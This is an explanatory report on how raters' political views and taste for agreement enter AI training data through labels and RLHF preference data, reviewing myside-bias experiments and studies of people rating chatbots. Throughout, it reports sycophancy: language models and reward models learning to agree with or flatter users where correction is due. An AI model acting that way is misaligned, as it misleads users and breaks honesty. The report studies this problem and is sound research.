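# How raters' political views and their preference for agreement affect AI training data

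## How human judgments enter AI training, and four ways a rater's views can affect them

Many AI systems learn partly from people's opinions of text. Developers hire workers to mark social media posts as toxic or harmless, or to pick the better of two chatbot answers, and then train the systems on these decisions. Researchers call these workers annotators, labelers or crowdworkers. This report calls them all raters.

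Raters have political opinions, and some of what they read involves politics, such as a chatbot user's question about rent control or a post with a joke about race that one reader finds hateful and another finds harmless. If raters' politics affect their judgments, and training carries that effect into the finished system, the views of a small workforce could affect how a widely used product handles public issues. Both conditions must hold, and the evidence on them is of very different kinds, from psychology experiments to tests on finished models.

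### Labels for classifiers

A classifier is a program that sorts texts into categories. Websites use toxicity classifiers to pick out abusive posts. To build one, researchers collect posts, have several raters mark each post, and combine the marks into a single label. Training then adjusts the program until its output matches the labels as closely as possible. Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *Annotators with Attitudes* that most earlier work on toxic language assumed each post had one correct label and obtained it by averaging a small group of raters' judgments.

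Averaging raters' judgments cancels out random mistakes, but not a tendency that most of the raters share. With three raters per post, a two-to-one vote depends on who happened to be working that day. Once the researchers store only a yes or a no, later users of the data can't tell a unanimous label from a contested one.

### Choices between answers

Chatbots run on language models, programs that first learn to predict the next word in a huge quantity of text. This alone does not make them answer questions helpfully, so developers train them further, often with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used RLHF to turn the language model GPT-3 into an assistant named InstructGPT.

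OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who began by writing demonstrations, which are good answers to prompts (whatever a user types in). The researchers then trained GPT-3 to imitate these answers. A contractor's opinions can enter the data at this stage, since someone who writes an answer about taxes decides which arguments to include.

Next, the contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's outputs for each prompt. The researchers split each ranking into pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer, which are called preference data. To save money, OpenAI had only one contractor judge most of the comparisons, so those judgments weren't averaged across raters, even in the crude way that toxicity labels are.

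The researchers then trained a second model, called a reward model, on the preference data. It takes a prompt and an answer and produces a single score. Training raises the scores of answers like those raters preferred, using a formula that relates the difference between two answers' scores to the odds that a rater would pick one over the other. The preference data includes the raters' choices but not their reasons.

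The contractors take no part in the last step. The language model answers fresh prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. For InstructGPT, this step used about 31,000 prompts and no human labels. A tilt in the reward model can therefore affect answers to prompts that no rater ever read. A penalty keeps the model from drifting too far from where it started. The strength of the push towards high scores is called optimisation pressure. Developers can also apply this pressure without further training by having the model write many answers to one prompt and keeping the one with the highest score. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) explain in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that a larger number of candidates means more pressure.

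Developers still collect such choices. Anthropic writes in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 that it engages workers who help improve its models through "preference selection", among other tasks. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* lists human-preference data among the material for the later stage of training. Both companies also use other material, which makes it harder to trace any given habit of a current model back to its raters. Anthropic, for example, mentions synthetic data from other models and a written constitution whose values the training aims to instill.

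### Four effects in one example

Suppose a user writes to a chatbot: "I'm in favour of a higher minimum wage. Would it do more good than harm?" The model produces two equally long and polite answers, one for a rise and one against. The main argument in the first is that a rise lifts the pay of people at the bottom. The main argument in the second is that employers would cut jobs and hours. A left-leaning rater who supports a rise and a right-leaning rater who opposes one then judge the pair.

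If the left-leaning rater picks the answer for a rise and the right-leaning rater picks the answer against it, their choices show an attitude effect, meaning that judgments of the same text differ along with the raters' attitudes. The term applies whatever the cause of the pattern. Not all disagreement is an attitude effect. The InstructGPT contractors agreed with each other only about 73% of the time, and tiredness, taste or uneven expertise could account for much of their disagreement. To show an attitude effect, researchers have to ask raters about their attitudes and find that those attitudes correlate with the labels. Sap and colleagues did this for toxicity. More conservative raters were less likely to rate anti-Black posts as toxic and more likely to rate posts in African American English as toxic. Many of the dialect posts were small talk with no political position, so an attitude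 effect can occur even when a text contains no argument to agree or disagree with.

The wage example involves an argument, and an obvious explanation for the raters' choices is that each favours their own side. Self-agreement is the tendency to favour the answer that matches the rater's own view. It does not depend on who asked, so the two raters would have made the same choices if the prompt had come from an opponent of the wage rise.

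Now suppose both raters pick the answer that supports a rise. The right-leaning rater disagrees with it but expects the user to like it, or feels it would be rude to contradict someone who has asked for help. This is user-agreement, which means favouring the answer that matches the view in the prompt, whether or not the rater shares it. Shapira and colleagues describe such a motive, in which a rater prefers the more supportive or face-saving response without holding the user's belief. If the user opposed a rise, both raters would pick the other answer. Because the two raters choose alike, user-agreement here produces no attitude effect, and only comparing left-leaning with right-leaning raters would not reveal it.

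Agreeing with a user is sometimes good service. Ouyang and colleagues asked their contractors to infer what the user intended, and a user who wants a speech in favour of a higher minimum wage should get one. Agreement becomes a problem when a user asks for an assessment and gets agreement instead. This is usually called sycophancy, which means agreeing with or validating a user when the claim calls for correction or qualification.

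Finally, a rater may prefer an answer without any favouritism, because it fits what they believe to be true. The right-leaning rater may have read that minimum wages reduce employment, believe it, and conclude in good faith that the answer against a rise is more accurate. This is often a sensible way to judge, and a nurse who rates medical answers should put some trust in answers that fit what nurses know. But judging this way passes on the rater's errors along with their knowledge, and it can affect ratings most where raters cannot look things up.

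Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested a similar situation in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They showed crowdworkers prompts in which a user states a misconception, each with one answer that corrected the user and another that agreed persuasively. The crowdworkers were not the user, and the researchers restricted their access to the internet and other fact-checking tools. Most preferred the correction, though less reliably for harder misconceptions. This is consistent with raters going by what seems plausible to them, but it does not isolate that effect, because the researchers graded difficulty by the probability that the model Claude 2 assigned to each misconception rather than by what each crowdworker believed.

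The table below shows which answer each tendency predicts the rater will choose in the wage example, depending on who wrote the prompt and who rates the answers.

| Author of the prompt | Rater | Self-agreement, or sincere inference | User-agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favours a rise | Left-leaning | Answer for | Answer for |
| Favours a rise | Right-leaning | Answer against | Answer for |
| Opposes a rise | Left-leaning | Answer for | Answer against |
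| Opposes a rise | Right-leaning | Answer against | Answer against |

Self-agreement and sincere inference share a column because they predict the same choice every time, so researchers cannot use this kind of preference data to tell them apart. They probably need different remedies. Fact-checking tools or expert raters should reduce honest error, but there is less reason to expect them to reduce raters' preference for their own side.

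### Who wrote the prompt

In the table, self-agreement and user-agreement differ only in the rows where the author and the rater hold different views. Whether a data set contains such cases depends on how the developers organise the work.

In author-coupled labelling, the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes an example from Anthropic. To collect data on helpfulness, the researchers asked crowdworkers to hold open-ended conversations with a model and, at each turn, choose the more helpful and honest of two responses. The researchers largely let the crowdworkers decide what "helpful" meant and did not expect them to check many facts. The crowdworkers often preferred responses with web links that did not work. At one stage, roughly 20 people produced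 about 80% of the data.

Under this arrangement, a crowdworker who supports the higher minimum wage writes the supportive prompt and then rates the answers to it. Unless the crowdworker is pretending to hold a different view, the user's view and the rater's view are the same, so the mismatched rows of the table never occur. Self-agreement and user-agreement then predict the same choices.

This ambiguity affects published findings. Sharma and colleagues analysed the helpfulness data from Anthropic's project and found that raters were somewhat more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's views. Shapira and colleagues cite this finding as consistent with raters supporting a user whose belief they don't share. But each user in those data was also the rater, so the finding is equally consistent with raters liking to read their own opinions.

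In independent labelling, someone other than the prompt's author rates the answers. InstructGPT's training data came mostly from this arrangement. OpenAI's customers wrote most of the prompts and contractors wrote the rest, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that a contractor could misread what a customer meant. A right-leaning rater will sometimes see a prompt from a supporter of the rise. If someone has recorded the rater's beliefs, the rater's choice can show whether they prefer answers that agree with their own view (self-agreement) or with the user's (user-agreement).

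Author-coupled labelling may affect the model as well as the analyst. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that it produces more sycophantic models than independent labelling does, because it aligns every rater's own opinion with the user's, but they do not test this.

### Fixed lean and mirroring

Raters' views could give a trained model two different tendencies. A model with a fixed lean favours the same side whoever is asking, for example by backing a higher minimum wage in reply to both supporters and opponents. A model that mirrors moves towards the asker's side, so it gives supporters the case for a rise and opponents the case against. Researchers can test for both tendencies by asking the question once as a supporter and once as an opponent, then comparing the answers. A model can also combine the two, for example by backing the rise strongly to supporters and weakly to opponents.

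User-agreement among raters should push a model towards mirroring under either labelling arrangement, but the effect of self-agreement depends on the arrangement. Suppose most raters lean left, some lean right, and all of them prefer answers that match their own views, regardless of the user's. With independent labelling, the answer supporting a rise wins most comparisons no matter who wrote the prompt, so the data favour a fixed lean. With author-coupled labelling, the answer supporting a rise wins on supporters' prompts and the answer opposing it wins on opponents' prompts, so the data favour mirroring even though no rater was trying to please the user.

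Political balance in the workforce is therefore a partial safeguard at best. An even split between left and right raters would tend to cancel a fixed lean under independent labelling, but it would not reduce mirroring that comes from author-coupled labelling or user-agreement. Shapira and colleagues similarly argue that a reward model can come to give higher scores to responses that agree with the user, even when the training data cover both sides of an issue.

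### The chain of claims

A rater's political views can affect the people who use a model only if four conditions hold. First, raters with different attitudes must judge the same text differently. Second, enough of that difference must enter the training data, which will not happen if very few prompts touch on politics or if raters with opposing views cancel each other out.

The reward model must also learn a rater's views, and one result from InstructGPT gives some reason to doubt that it will. Ouyang and colleagues split their contractors into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted the choices of the excluded group with 69.6% accuracy, against 72.4% for the groups they were trained on. Much of what they learned was therefore common to all the contractors. However, OpenAI had selected those contractors partly for their agreement with its own researchers.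 The accuracy figures also average over tasks such as stories, summaries and brainstorming, so they could easily hide disagreement on a political question such as the minimum wage.

Lastly, the trained model must show the difference, and the raters must be the cause, which is hard to establish. The InstructGPT contractors followed instructions that OpenAI's researchers had written, so a lean in their choices could come from the instructions. Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in Claude 2 at the very start of its reinforcement learning and concluded that earlier stages of training had probably contributed. A model whose answers favour a higher minimum wage may have picked up that lean from its raters or from the internet text it was first trained on, and its answers alone are not enough to tell which.

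## Laboratory experiments on how people judge arguments they agree with

Long before chatbots existed, psychologists studied whether people with different attitudes judge the same text differently. They call it myside bias when people judge evidence or arguments more favourably for supporting their own position. Self-agreement among raters would be an example. In the experiments most similar to a rater's job, researchers who know each person's side on a disputed topic ask them to read short texts about it and rate the quality of each.

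### Two camps mark the same studies

In the best-known of these experiments, Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979) asked students to assess research on the death penalty. They surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates and chose 48 with firm, consistent views, half in favour of capital punishment and half against. Each student read about two invented studies, one with evidence that executions deter murder and one with evidence that they do not. The researchers varied which of two methods went with which conclusion, so neither conclusion had the better method overall. The students also read criticisms of each study, then rated how well it was conducted and how convincing it was, on scales from −8 to 8.

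In *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, Guess and Coppock (2020) repeated the procedure online with 118 people in 2014. The table gives the average ratings of how well each study was carried out.

| Conclusion of the invented study | Supporters, 1979 | Opponents, 1979 | Supporters, 2014 | Opponents, 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executions deter murder | 1.5 | −2.1 | 4.0 | −0.6 |
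| Executions do not deter murder | −1.6 | −0.3 | 0.8 | 2.3 |

In the 1979 experiment by Lord and colleagues, supporters of the death penalty rated the study that backed their view 3.1 points above the one that opposed it. Opponents favoured the study on their side by 1.8 points, but they rated it as roughly neutral and the other more harshly. In 2014 the gaps were 3.2 and 2.8 points, so the pattern is not limited to Stanford students of the 1970s. It may depend partly on participants having strong opinions, since Lord and colleagues left out two thirds of the students they had surveyed.

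### The effort people put into disagreeing

Lord and colleagues suspected that people accept evidence for their own views at face value and scrutinize evidence against them. Edwards and Smith (1996), in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, tested this idea on 54 University of Michigan undergraduates who had stated their opinions four to six weeks earlier. The students read 14 arguments on a computer, one for and one against on each of seven issues. Each argument had a single premise and a conclusion, such as that the death penalty should be abolished because courts might sentence innocent people to death. Edwards and Smith told students to rate only how far the conclusion followed from the premise, and stressed that this was different from agreeing with it.

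On five of the seven issues, students rated opposing arguments roughly half as strong as arguments on their own side, and spent longer reading the opposing ones. The researchers then gave the students three minutes per issue to write their thoughts about one of the conclusions. Students who disagreed with a conclusion generally wrote more, and most of it was counterargument. Edwards and Smith infer that people search their memory for counterarguments when they read an argument they disagree with, but not when they read one they like, so they don't notice its weaknesses.

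Students with moderate views leaned the same way on all 14 arguments, but for most the link was too weak to be statistically reliable in such a small group. The two issues without a clear gap were executing murderers under 16 and randomly checking drivers' blood alcohol. Students said they knew least about these issues, and Edwards and Smith suggest students were less motivated to argue back.

Taber and Lodge (2006), in *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*, thought such bare arguments were too tame to provoke a partisan reaction. They took arguments on gun control and affirmative action from publications by interest groups and parties, and edited them to similar length and complexity. In two experiments, 126 and 136 students in introductory politics courses at Stony Brook University each rated four arguments for a policy and four against it on a scale from 0 to 100.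 The researchers repeatedly told the students to set their feelings aside, and warned them they would have to explain the controversy to other students. Participants with strong views still gave higher ratings to the arguments they agreed with, and so did those who scored well on a quiz about politics.

Taber and Lodge had expected the result for knowledgeable students, reasoning that people who know more have more material for counterarguments. General intelligence seems to matter less in either direction. Stanovich and West (2007) ran two experiments with 1,484 university students, making eight comparisons between groups whose personal status gave them different perspectives on an issue. They found very little evidence that the bias was smaller among students with higher cognitive ability. Stanovich, West and Toplak (2013) reviewed research using several other kinds of task and reached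 the same conclusion. Developers should therefore not expect more intelligent or better-informed raters to be less partisan.

### When the question is only about logic

Opinions also affect judgments of pure logic, where they are irrelevant. In experiments on belief bias, people judge whether a conclusion follows from its premises. For example, the premises might be that every mammal breathes air and every whale breathes air, and the conclusion that every whale is a mammal. The conclusion is true but does not follow, since the same reasoning would make every sparrow a mammal. Edwards and Smith report that people are more likely to accept an invalid conclusion as valid when they already believe it. Most theorists at the time attributed this to a shortcut that people use when the reasoning gets too hard for them. On that account, people can make the mistake without wanting to defend their beliefs.

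Wolfe and Kurby (2016), in *Belief in the Claim of an Argument Increases Perceived Argument Soundness*, recorded people's beliefs about spanking and television violence, then had them judge one-sentence everyday arguments on those topics. In the first experiment, people's beliefs did not predict how well they told sound arguments from unsound ones, but they were readier to call an argument sound when they believed its claim. A rater could therefore be equally good at spotting bad arguments on both sides and still rate one side's arguments higher.

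In an experiment reported in PsyPost's *People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions*, researchers had people rate good and deliberately bad arguments. Whether an argument fitted a person's beliefs affected the rating about three times as much as whether it was good. The order of the questions did not seem to matter, so the effect did not arise because people had just been reminded of their opinions. The ratio depends on how bad the researchers made the bad arguments, so it should not be taken as general.

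### Liberals and conservatives

Most of these experiments used students and a few topics. Ditto, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *At Least Bias Is Bipartisan*, pooled 51 experiments with more than 18,000 participants. All of them measured whether people evaluate otherwise identical information more favourably when it supports their politics. Overall, people did, and liberals and conservatives did so to roughly the same degree. The pattern held for judgments of scientific information and policy ideas, according to *Bias Is Blind*, the Association for Psychological Science's summary of the work.

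Baron and Jost (2019), in *False Equivalence*, dispute the finding of equal bias. They argue that researchers chose the issues and materials in those experiments for other purposes, and that these choices tended to hide any difference between liberals and conservatives. Ditto and colleagues respond in *Partisan Bias and Its Discontents* (2019) that the experiments covered a wide range of central political conflicts and gave both sides comparable chances to show bias. But they accept that their results do not settle whether the two sides are equally biased in general.

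This dispute matters for AI training. If one side favours its own arguments more strongly than the other does, the training data would lean towards that side even with raters split equally between left and right.

### The case that the raters are being rational

Baron and Jost also object that nearly all the experiments above may measure rational updating rather than bias. People who disagree about politics also disagree about the facts, and a sensible person trusts a surprising result less. Bayes' rule is the formula for how much a piece of evidence should change a belief, given how likely that evidence would be if the belief were true and if it were false. Gerber and Green (1999), in *Misperceptions About Perceptual Bias*, used it as the standard for judging whether people handle political information fairly, and challenged the traditional view that partisanship distorts how people see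 events.

A small calculation shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a careful study always gets the right answer, while a careless one is right half the time. Two readers think any new study is equally likely to be careful or careless. One is 90% sure that executions deter murder, and the other puts the chance at 10%. Both then read a study that finds no deterrence.

The believer thinks a careful study had a 10% chance of producing that result and a careless one had a 50% chance. By Bayes' rule, the believer's probability that this study was careful drops from 50% to about 17%. The doubter thinks a careful study had a 90% chance, so the doubter's probability rises to about 64%. The two readers would rate the study very differently, much as the students did in 1979, even though neither wants a particular answer.

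Tappin, Pennycook and Rand, in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, argue that the standard designs often undermine conclusions about motive, because comparing Democrats with Republicans, or results that favor a person's side with results that don't, changes what people expect to be true as well as what they want to be true. A gap in ratings could come from either. If a rater's expectations produce the gap, the rater is making the sincere inference described earlier.

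The believer in the example trusts the study little but still learns from it, going from 90% to 75% sure of deterrence. Gerber and Green recognised this possibility, and Guess and Coppock observed it when they randomly assigned people to receive different amounts of evidence for or against a position. In one experiment, people watched videos about the minimum wage. After adjusting for people's initial views, the researchers estimated that a full dose of arguments against a rise lowered the hourly minimum that Democrats wanted by about $1.38, while a full dose of arguments for a rise increased the figure that Republicans wanted by about $0.80. So people do not simply ignore arguments from the other side, although these results can't show whether they changed their views as much as they should have.

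Lord and colleagues reported that students said their views had become more extreme after reading one study on each side. The calculation does not predict this, since the two studies should cancel out in the example. But the students were estimating their own change of mind, and Guess and Coppock write that no repetition of the experiment has found this polarisation by comparing people's opinions before and after. Taber and Lodge did find it with a before-and-after measure, using their more provocative arguments, especially among people with strong views and good political knowledge. Polarisation may therefore occur under some conditions, but it is much less dependable than the gap in ratings.

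### Designs that can separate motive from belief

To tell the two explanations apart, researchers have to change what people want to be true while holding constant what they think is true. One way is to pick a subject on which people have no opinion and give only some of them a personal stake. Edwards and Smith describe two experiments of this kind. Ziva Kunda had people assess an argument linking caffeine to a disease that supposedly affected only women, and women found the argument weaker than men did. Peter Ditto and David Lopez gave people a fake saliva test for an enzyme deficiency. Those who believed they had the deficiency rated the test as less accurate and thought of more alternative explanations for the result. The participants hadn't studied these subjects, so their wishes seem to explain the results better than their prior beliefs do. However, a student who feels healthy has some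 reason to doubt a test that reports a deficiency, and neither experiment involved a political topic.

A second experiment by Edwards and Smith dealt more directly with politics. They selected 85 Brown University undergraduates with clear views on the death penalty and similar scores on a test of knowledge about it. The students rated one argument against the death penalty. Among those who disagreed with it, the ones with stronger feelings rated it lower and wrote more counterarguments, even though their opinions were no more extreme. They also repeated the same point in different words, which is hard to defend as careful checking because restating an objection doesn't make it stronger. This is some of the better evidence for a motive, but the researchers measured feelings rather than assigning them at random, so students who felt strongly could also have been more certain of the underlying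 facts.

Edwards and Smith think it is somewhat reasonable to examine arguments one disagrees with more closely. Checking takes effort, and a fallacy is more likely in an argument for a conclusion that seems false. Similarly, a scientist whose experiment gives a result that seems impossible will look for a fault in the equipment before revising the theory.

Tests of logic partly avoid this problem. When people are asked only whether a conclusion follows from its premises, their beliefs about the conclusion are irrelevant, so letting those beliefs affect the answer is an error rather than a rational inference. The error isn't necessarily motivated, since the shortcut explanation of belief bias could also account for it. Researchers could also ask people how likely they think a specific claim is, then compare supporters of different parties who gave the same answer. If their judgments still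 differed, that would suggest a motive, provided that the question had captured all the relevant beliefs.

The gap in ratings is well established on this evidence. Both explanations for it are probably partly right, but the political experiments don't show how much each contributes.

### From the laboratory to rating AI answers

The laboratory task is fairly similar to rating AI responses. Raters also read short texts and judge their quality, often without looking anything up. Like the students in the experiments by Edwards and Smith and by Taber and Lodge, they are instructed to apply a standard other than their own agreement. Those instructions did not stop the students from favoring arguments they agreed with, so a line about neutrality in raters' guidelines is unlikely to stop raters from doing the same.

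Pay could make more difference. The Michigan students received a flat $5 and the Stony Brook students received course credit, whatever ratings they gave. A rater whose employer checks their work has a reason to be careful, but also a reason to guess what the employer wants. Raters may also be in more of a hurry than the students were. Haste could reduce the bias if it comes mainly from a long search for counterarguments, but could make it worse if it comes from a mental shortcut.

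Raters also often choose between two answers, whereas participants in these experiments scored each text separately. When two answers are equally good, a slight preference for the rater's own side decides the choice, which is recorded just as it would be if the rater had found one answer far better. The same preference has no effect on the choice, and so doesn't appear in the data, if one answer is plainly better written or more accurate.

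Most importantly, many raters have no stake in what they read, such as two summaries of a cooking article. Researchers chose the death penalty and gun control because people care about them, and the gap disappeared on two issues that the Michigan students knew little about. The laboratory results therefore give reason to expect that raters' attitudes will affect their judgments on the minority of prompts that touch on their convictions, but little reason to expect this on the rest.

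Participants in these experiments also judged arguments only for themselves, whereas a chatbot's answer goes to a user who may hold a different opinion. The experiments are therefore evidence about self-agreement and sincere inference, but they do not test user-agreement.

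## Experiments in which people rate AI answers that agree or disagree with them

Several research groups have varied whether a chatbot agrees with someone and measured how people rate it. In most of these experiments, the rater is also the user, as in author-coupled labelling. In others, people rate answers to someone else's prompt.

### Political conversations

Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, ran three experiments with a total of 3,285 participants. Hedrih (2026) describes the experiments in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”*. In the first, 1,083 Americans each had a short conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o. One group discussed gun control with a chatbot instructed to validate and affirm their perspective. Another group's chatbot was instructed to question their beliefs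 and open them up to alternatives. A third group discussed gun control with GPT-4o without special instructions, and a control group talked about owning dogs and cats. Participants rated their agreement with gun control, and their certainty about it, before and after the conversation. The researchers also measured how much participants enjoyed the chat and how biased they thought the chatbot was.

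The second experiment, with 1,019 people, used GPT-5 and three other topics: abortion, immigration and universal healthcare. For the third, with 1,183 people, the researchers added Claude and Gemini and split both the agreeable and the disagreeable chatbots into a version that supplied facts and a version that only validated or disagreed.

People consistently preferred the agreeable chatbots and chose to interact with them. They also saw these chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased. The researchers had instructed neither kind to be even-handed, so an onlooker would probably have called both biased. A developer who asks raters to report political bias may therefore get reports of disagreement instead, at least when raters judge their own conversations.

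Each participant was both user and rater, so the experiments can't show whether raters prefer answers that agree with their own views or with the user's. The third experiment gives some evidence on sincere inference, the possibility that people prefer agreeable answers because the claims seem more accurate. The facts a chatbot presented drove the changes in people's attitudes, but their enjoyment came from validation. If people had enjoyed the agreeable chatbot only because it seemed more accurate, the facts should have mattered more to their enjoyment. But enjoyment is a poor substitute for a judgment of quality, since someone can enjoy a compliment without thinking it informative.

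The conversations changed opinions slightly. *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that the agreeable chatbot made attitudes about 2.7 percentage points more extreme and raised certainty by about 4 points, while the disagreeable one made attitudes about 2.3 points less extreme than in the control group. GPT-4o without special instructions did not significantly increase extremity. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) reports that conversations with a measurably sycophantic AI made people's decisions less extreme. Raters therefore seem unlikely to become much more partisan just by working with ordinary chatbots, though a rater may have hundreds of conversations and these experiments tested only brief ones.

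Rathje and colleagues included roughly equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, so their averages reflect both parties. But those averages can't show whether one party dislikes disagreement more than the other.

A chatbot that disagrees with people about gun control may also sound like a member of the other party, and they might dislike it for that reason alone. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026) varied the chatbot's party and its position separately. They had 1,983 American Democrats and Republicans choose a political issue and write down their position. Each person then had up to four exchanges with a chatbot built on GPT-4.1. The researchers randomly assigned whether the chatbot presented itself as a member of the participant's own party or the other one, and whether it took the participant's side on the issue. They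 told it to stay civil. Afterwards, participants rated their satisfaction on a five-point scale.

The table shows how far average satisfaction fell below its level in the most popular condition, an agreeing chatbot from the participant's own party.

| Party the chatbot claimed | Chatbot agreed | Chatbot disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Participant's own party | (comparison group) | −0.80 |
| The other party | −0.28 | −0.71 |

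Disagreement lowered satisfaction by 0.80 points when the chatbot claimed to be from the participant's party, and by 0.43 points when it claimed to be from the other party. The party label had a smaller effect, and made little difference when the chatbot disagreed. These figures may understate the effect of disagreement, because only 1,456 participants passed a check that they had perceived the chatbot's stance as intended.

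The larger drop in satisfaction within people's own party is hard to explain only by people sincerely concluding that a chatbot that disagrees with them is probably wrong. People presumably trust their own party more, so they should have been readier to believe a disagreeing chatbot from their own side. However, participants may have found a fellow partisan who disagreed unrealistic, and their satisfaction may have depended on more than how accurate they thought the chatbot was.

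Kim and colleagues also scored the participants' own messages for qualities such as how fully they explained themselves and responded to the chatbot. Participants who talked to the disagreeing chatbot from the other party wrote the highest-scoring messages, even though they were much less satisfied with their conversations than the comparison group was. A developer who trained a model on satisfaction ratings would push it away from the kind of conversation in which people argued most carefully.

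### Advice about personal conflicts

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked people directly about the quality of a chatbot's answers in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in *Science*. Their three experiments had 2,405 American participants and dealt with quarrels between people, such as those described on r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where users vote on whether the person telling the story behaved badly.

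In the first two experiments, participants imagined being in one of four such disputes. Reddit users had judged the person in each dispute to be in the wrong, but GPT-4o had affirmed what the person did. Participants read either a reply that took the person's side or one that matched the Reddit verdict. In the third experiment, participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight turns. The agreeable chatbot endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial systems do.

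The table shows the estimated effect of agreement, compared with disagreement, in points on seven-point scales.

| Rating | Imagined dispute, 804 people | Imagined dispute, 801 people | Own conflict, 800 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the answer | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's competence | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
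| Willingness to return | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |

Cheng and colleagues report that agreement raised quality ratings by roughly 9% to 15%. In the first and third experiments, it also raised trust by 6% to 9% and willingness to use the chatbot again by 13%. Agreement changed people's view of their own conduct more than their view of the chatbot. Many participants still described the agreeable chatbot as objective, fair or honest, much as people in the political experiments saw agreement as a lack of bias.

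Cheng and colleagues tested two other explanations for the higher ratings. In the first experiment, they wrote each reply in either a warm, human-like style or a neutral, machine-like one. The style did not significantly change quality ratings, so the preference for agreement was not just a liking for friendly wording. In the second experiment, they told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. People rated the same text 0.64 points higher in quality when they thought a person had written it, but agreement raised ratings in both groups.

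The researchers had no neutral condition to compare against. They found that people often took "neutral" replies as implicit approval. The experiments therefore can't show whether people reward agreement, punish criticism, or both. The difference would matter for training, because a model that only learned to avoid criticism could stay silent on a user's mistakes without praising the user.

Like the political conversations, the chats about real conflicts cannot separate self-agreement from user-agreement. Participants may also have sincerely inferred that the supportive replies were more accurate, since they knew the facts of the quarrel and the chatbot had only their account. That explanation is weaker for the imagined disputes, where participants had no private knowledge. If they shared the Reddit users' judgment and rated replies by what seemed true, they would have preferred the critical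 reply. They rated the supportive one higher, which suggests that they were rating as the person in the story would. But the researchers did not ask participants for their opinion of the dispute before they read a reply, so some may have disagreed with the Reddit users.

### How these conversations compare with paid rating

The conversations are most similar to the work of Anthropic's crowdworkers, who also rated their own chats. Those crowdworkers chose between two responses at every turn, whereas Cheng and colleagues showed each participant only one kind of answer. Seeing both kinds could weaken the preference for agreement, because a reader can notice that the critical answer includes something the flattering one leaves out. It could also strengthen the preference by making the criticism more conspicuous.

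The two answers a rater compares for real training data also tend to differ less than the ones in these experiments. Researchers told one chatbot to agree with the user and another to challenge them, but a developer often draws both answers from the same model with the same instructions. If both answers take the user's side, a rater who likes agreement has little reason to prefer one over the other on that basis. The effects in the table are therefore not estimates of how much a typical rating shifts.

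The raters' motives also differ. Participants in the third experiment by Cheng and colleagues discussed conflicts that mattered to them, whereas a crowdworker who needs a topic for the next conversation may care much less about the answer. A crowdworker also has instructions to follow and an employer who may check the work. In both respects, members of the public who rate a chatbot's replies to their own questions resemble the participants more than paid raters do.

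The comparison is weakest for independent labelling. OpenAI's contractors mostly judged answers to prompts that customers had written, so they had less reason to feel flattered or criticised. To find out whether such raters also favour agreement, researchers need to have people rate conversations they took no part in.

### Rating answers to someone else

In *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026) set out to develop a questionnaire for measuring sycophancy. In two of their samples, of 291 and 295 people, each participant read a conversation between a user and a chatbot about a moral or personal matter. The chatbot had been instructed either to agree and flatter or to challenge the user's view. Participants rated how much it agreed without criticism, flattered and tried to please, and how enthusiastic it was. They also rated the quality of its information,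 how much they trusted it and whether they would use it.

The table gives the correlations with rated information quality. A correlation of 0 means that two ratings have no linear relation, and 1 or −1 means a perfect linear relation.

| What readers saw in the chatbot | First sample | Second sample |
|---|---|---|
| Uncritical agreement | −0.08 | 0.00 |
| Flattery and eagerness to please | −0.27 | −0.33 |
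| Enthusiasm | 0.26 | 0.26 |

Outside readers who saw more agreement did not rate the information as better, trust the chatbot more, or express more interest in using it. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, the people receiving the agreement gave higher ratings on all three. The difference suggests that independent raters favor agreement with the user less than one might expect from the conversations about people's own opinions and quarrels.

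Despite the near-zero correlation between agreement and quality, readers may have slightly favoured agreement that came without obvious flattery. They disliked flattery, and chatbots that seemed to agree more also seemed to flatter more, with correlations of 0.61 and 0.49 in the two samples. When perceived flattery is held constant, by applying the standard formula to the published figures, the correlation between agreement and quality is about 0.11 in the first sample and 0.20 in the second. These are still correlations between ratings by the same people, and a reader who liked an answer may have been less inclined to call it flattering.

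Readers may also have preferred the chatbot that agreed with their own view. If half of them thought the user was right, that half might have preferred the chatbot that agreed with the user, while the other half preferred the one that challenged the user. These preferences would cancel out in the average. Rehani and colleagues could not test for this because they did not record readers' own views on the topics discussed.

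The misconception experiment by Sharma and colleagues has the same limitation, but it lets raters' choices be checked against a correct answer. The researchers assembled 266 misconceptions, grouped them into eight levels of difficulty and had five crowdworkers choose between a correction of each one and a persuasive answer that agreed with it. The false belief was someone else's, so raters could choose the correction without admitting a mistake.

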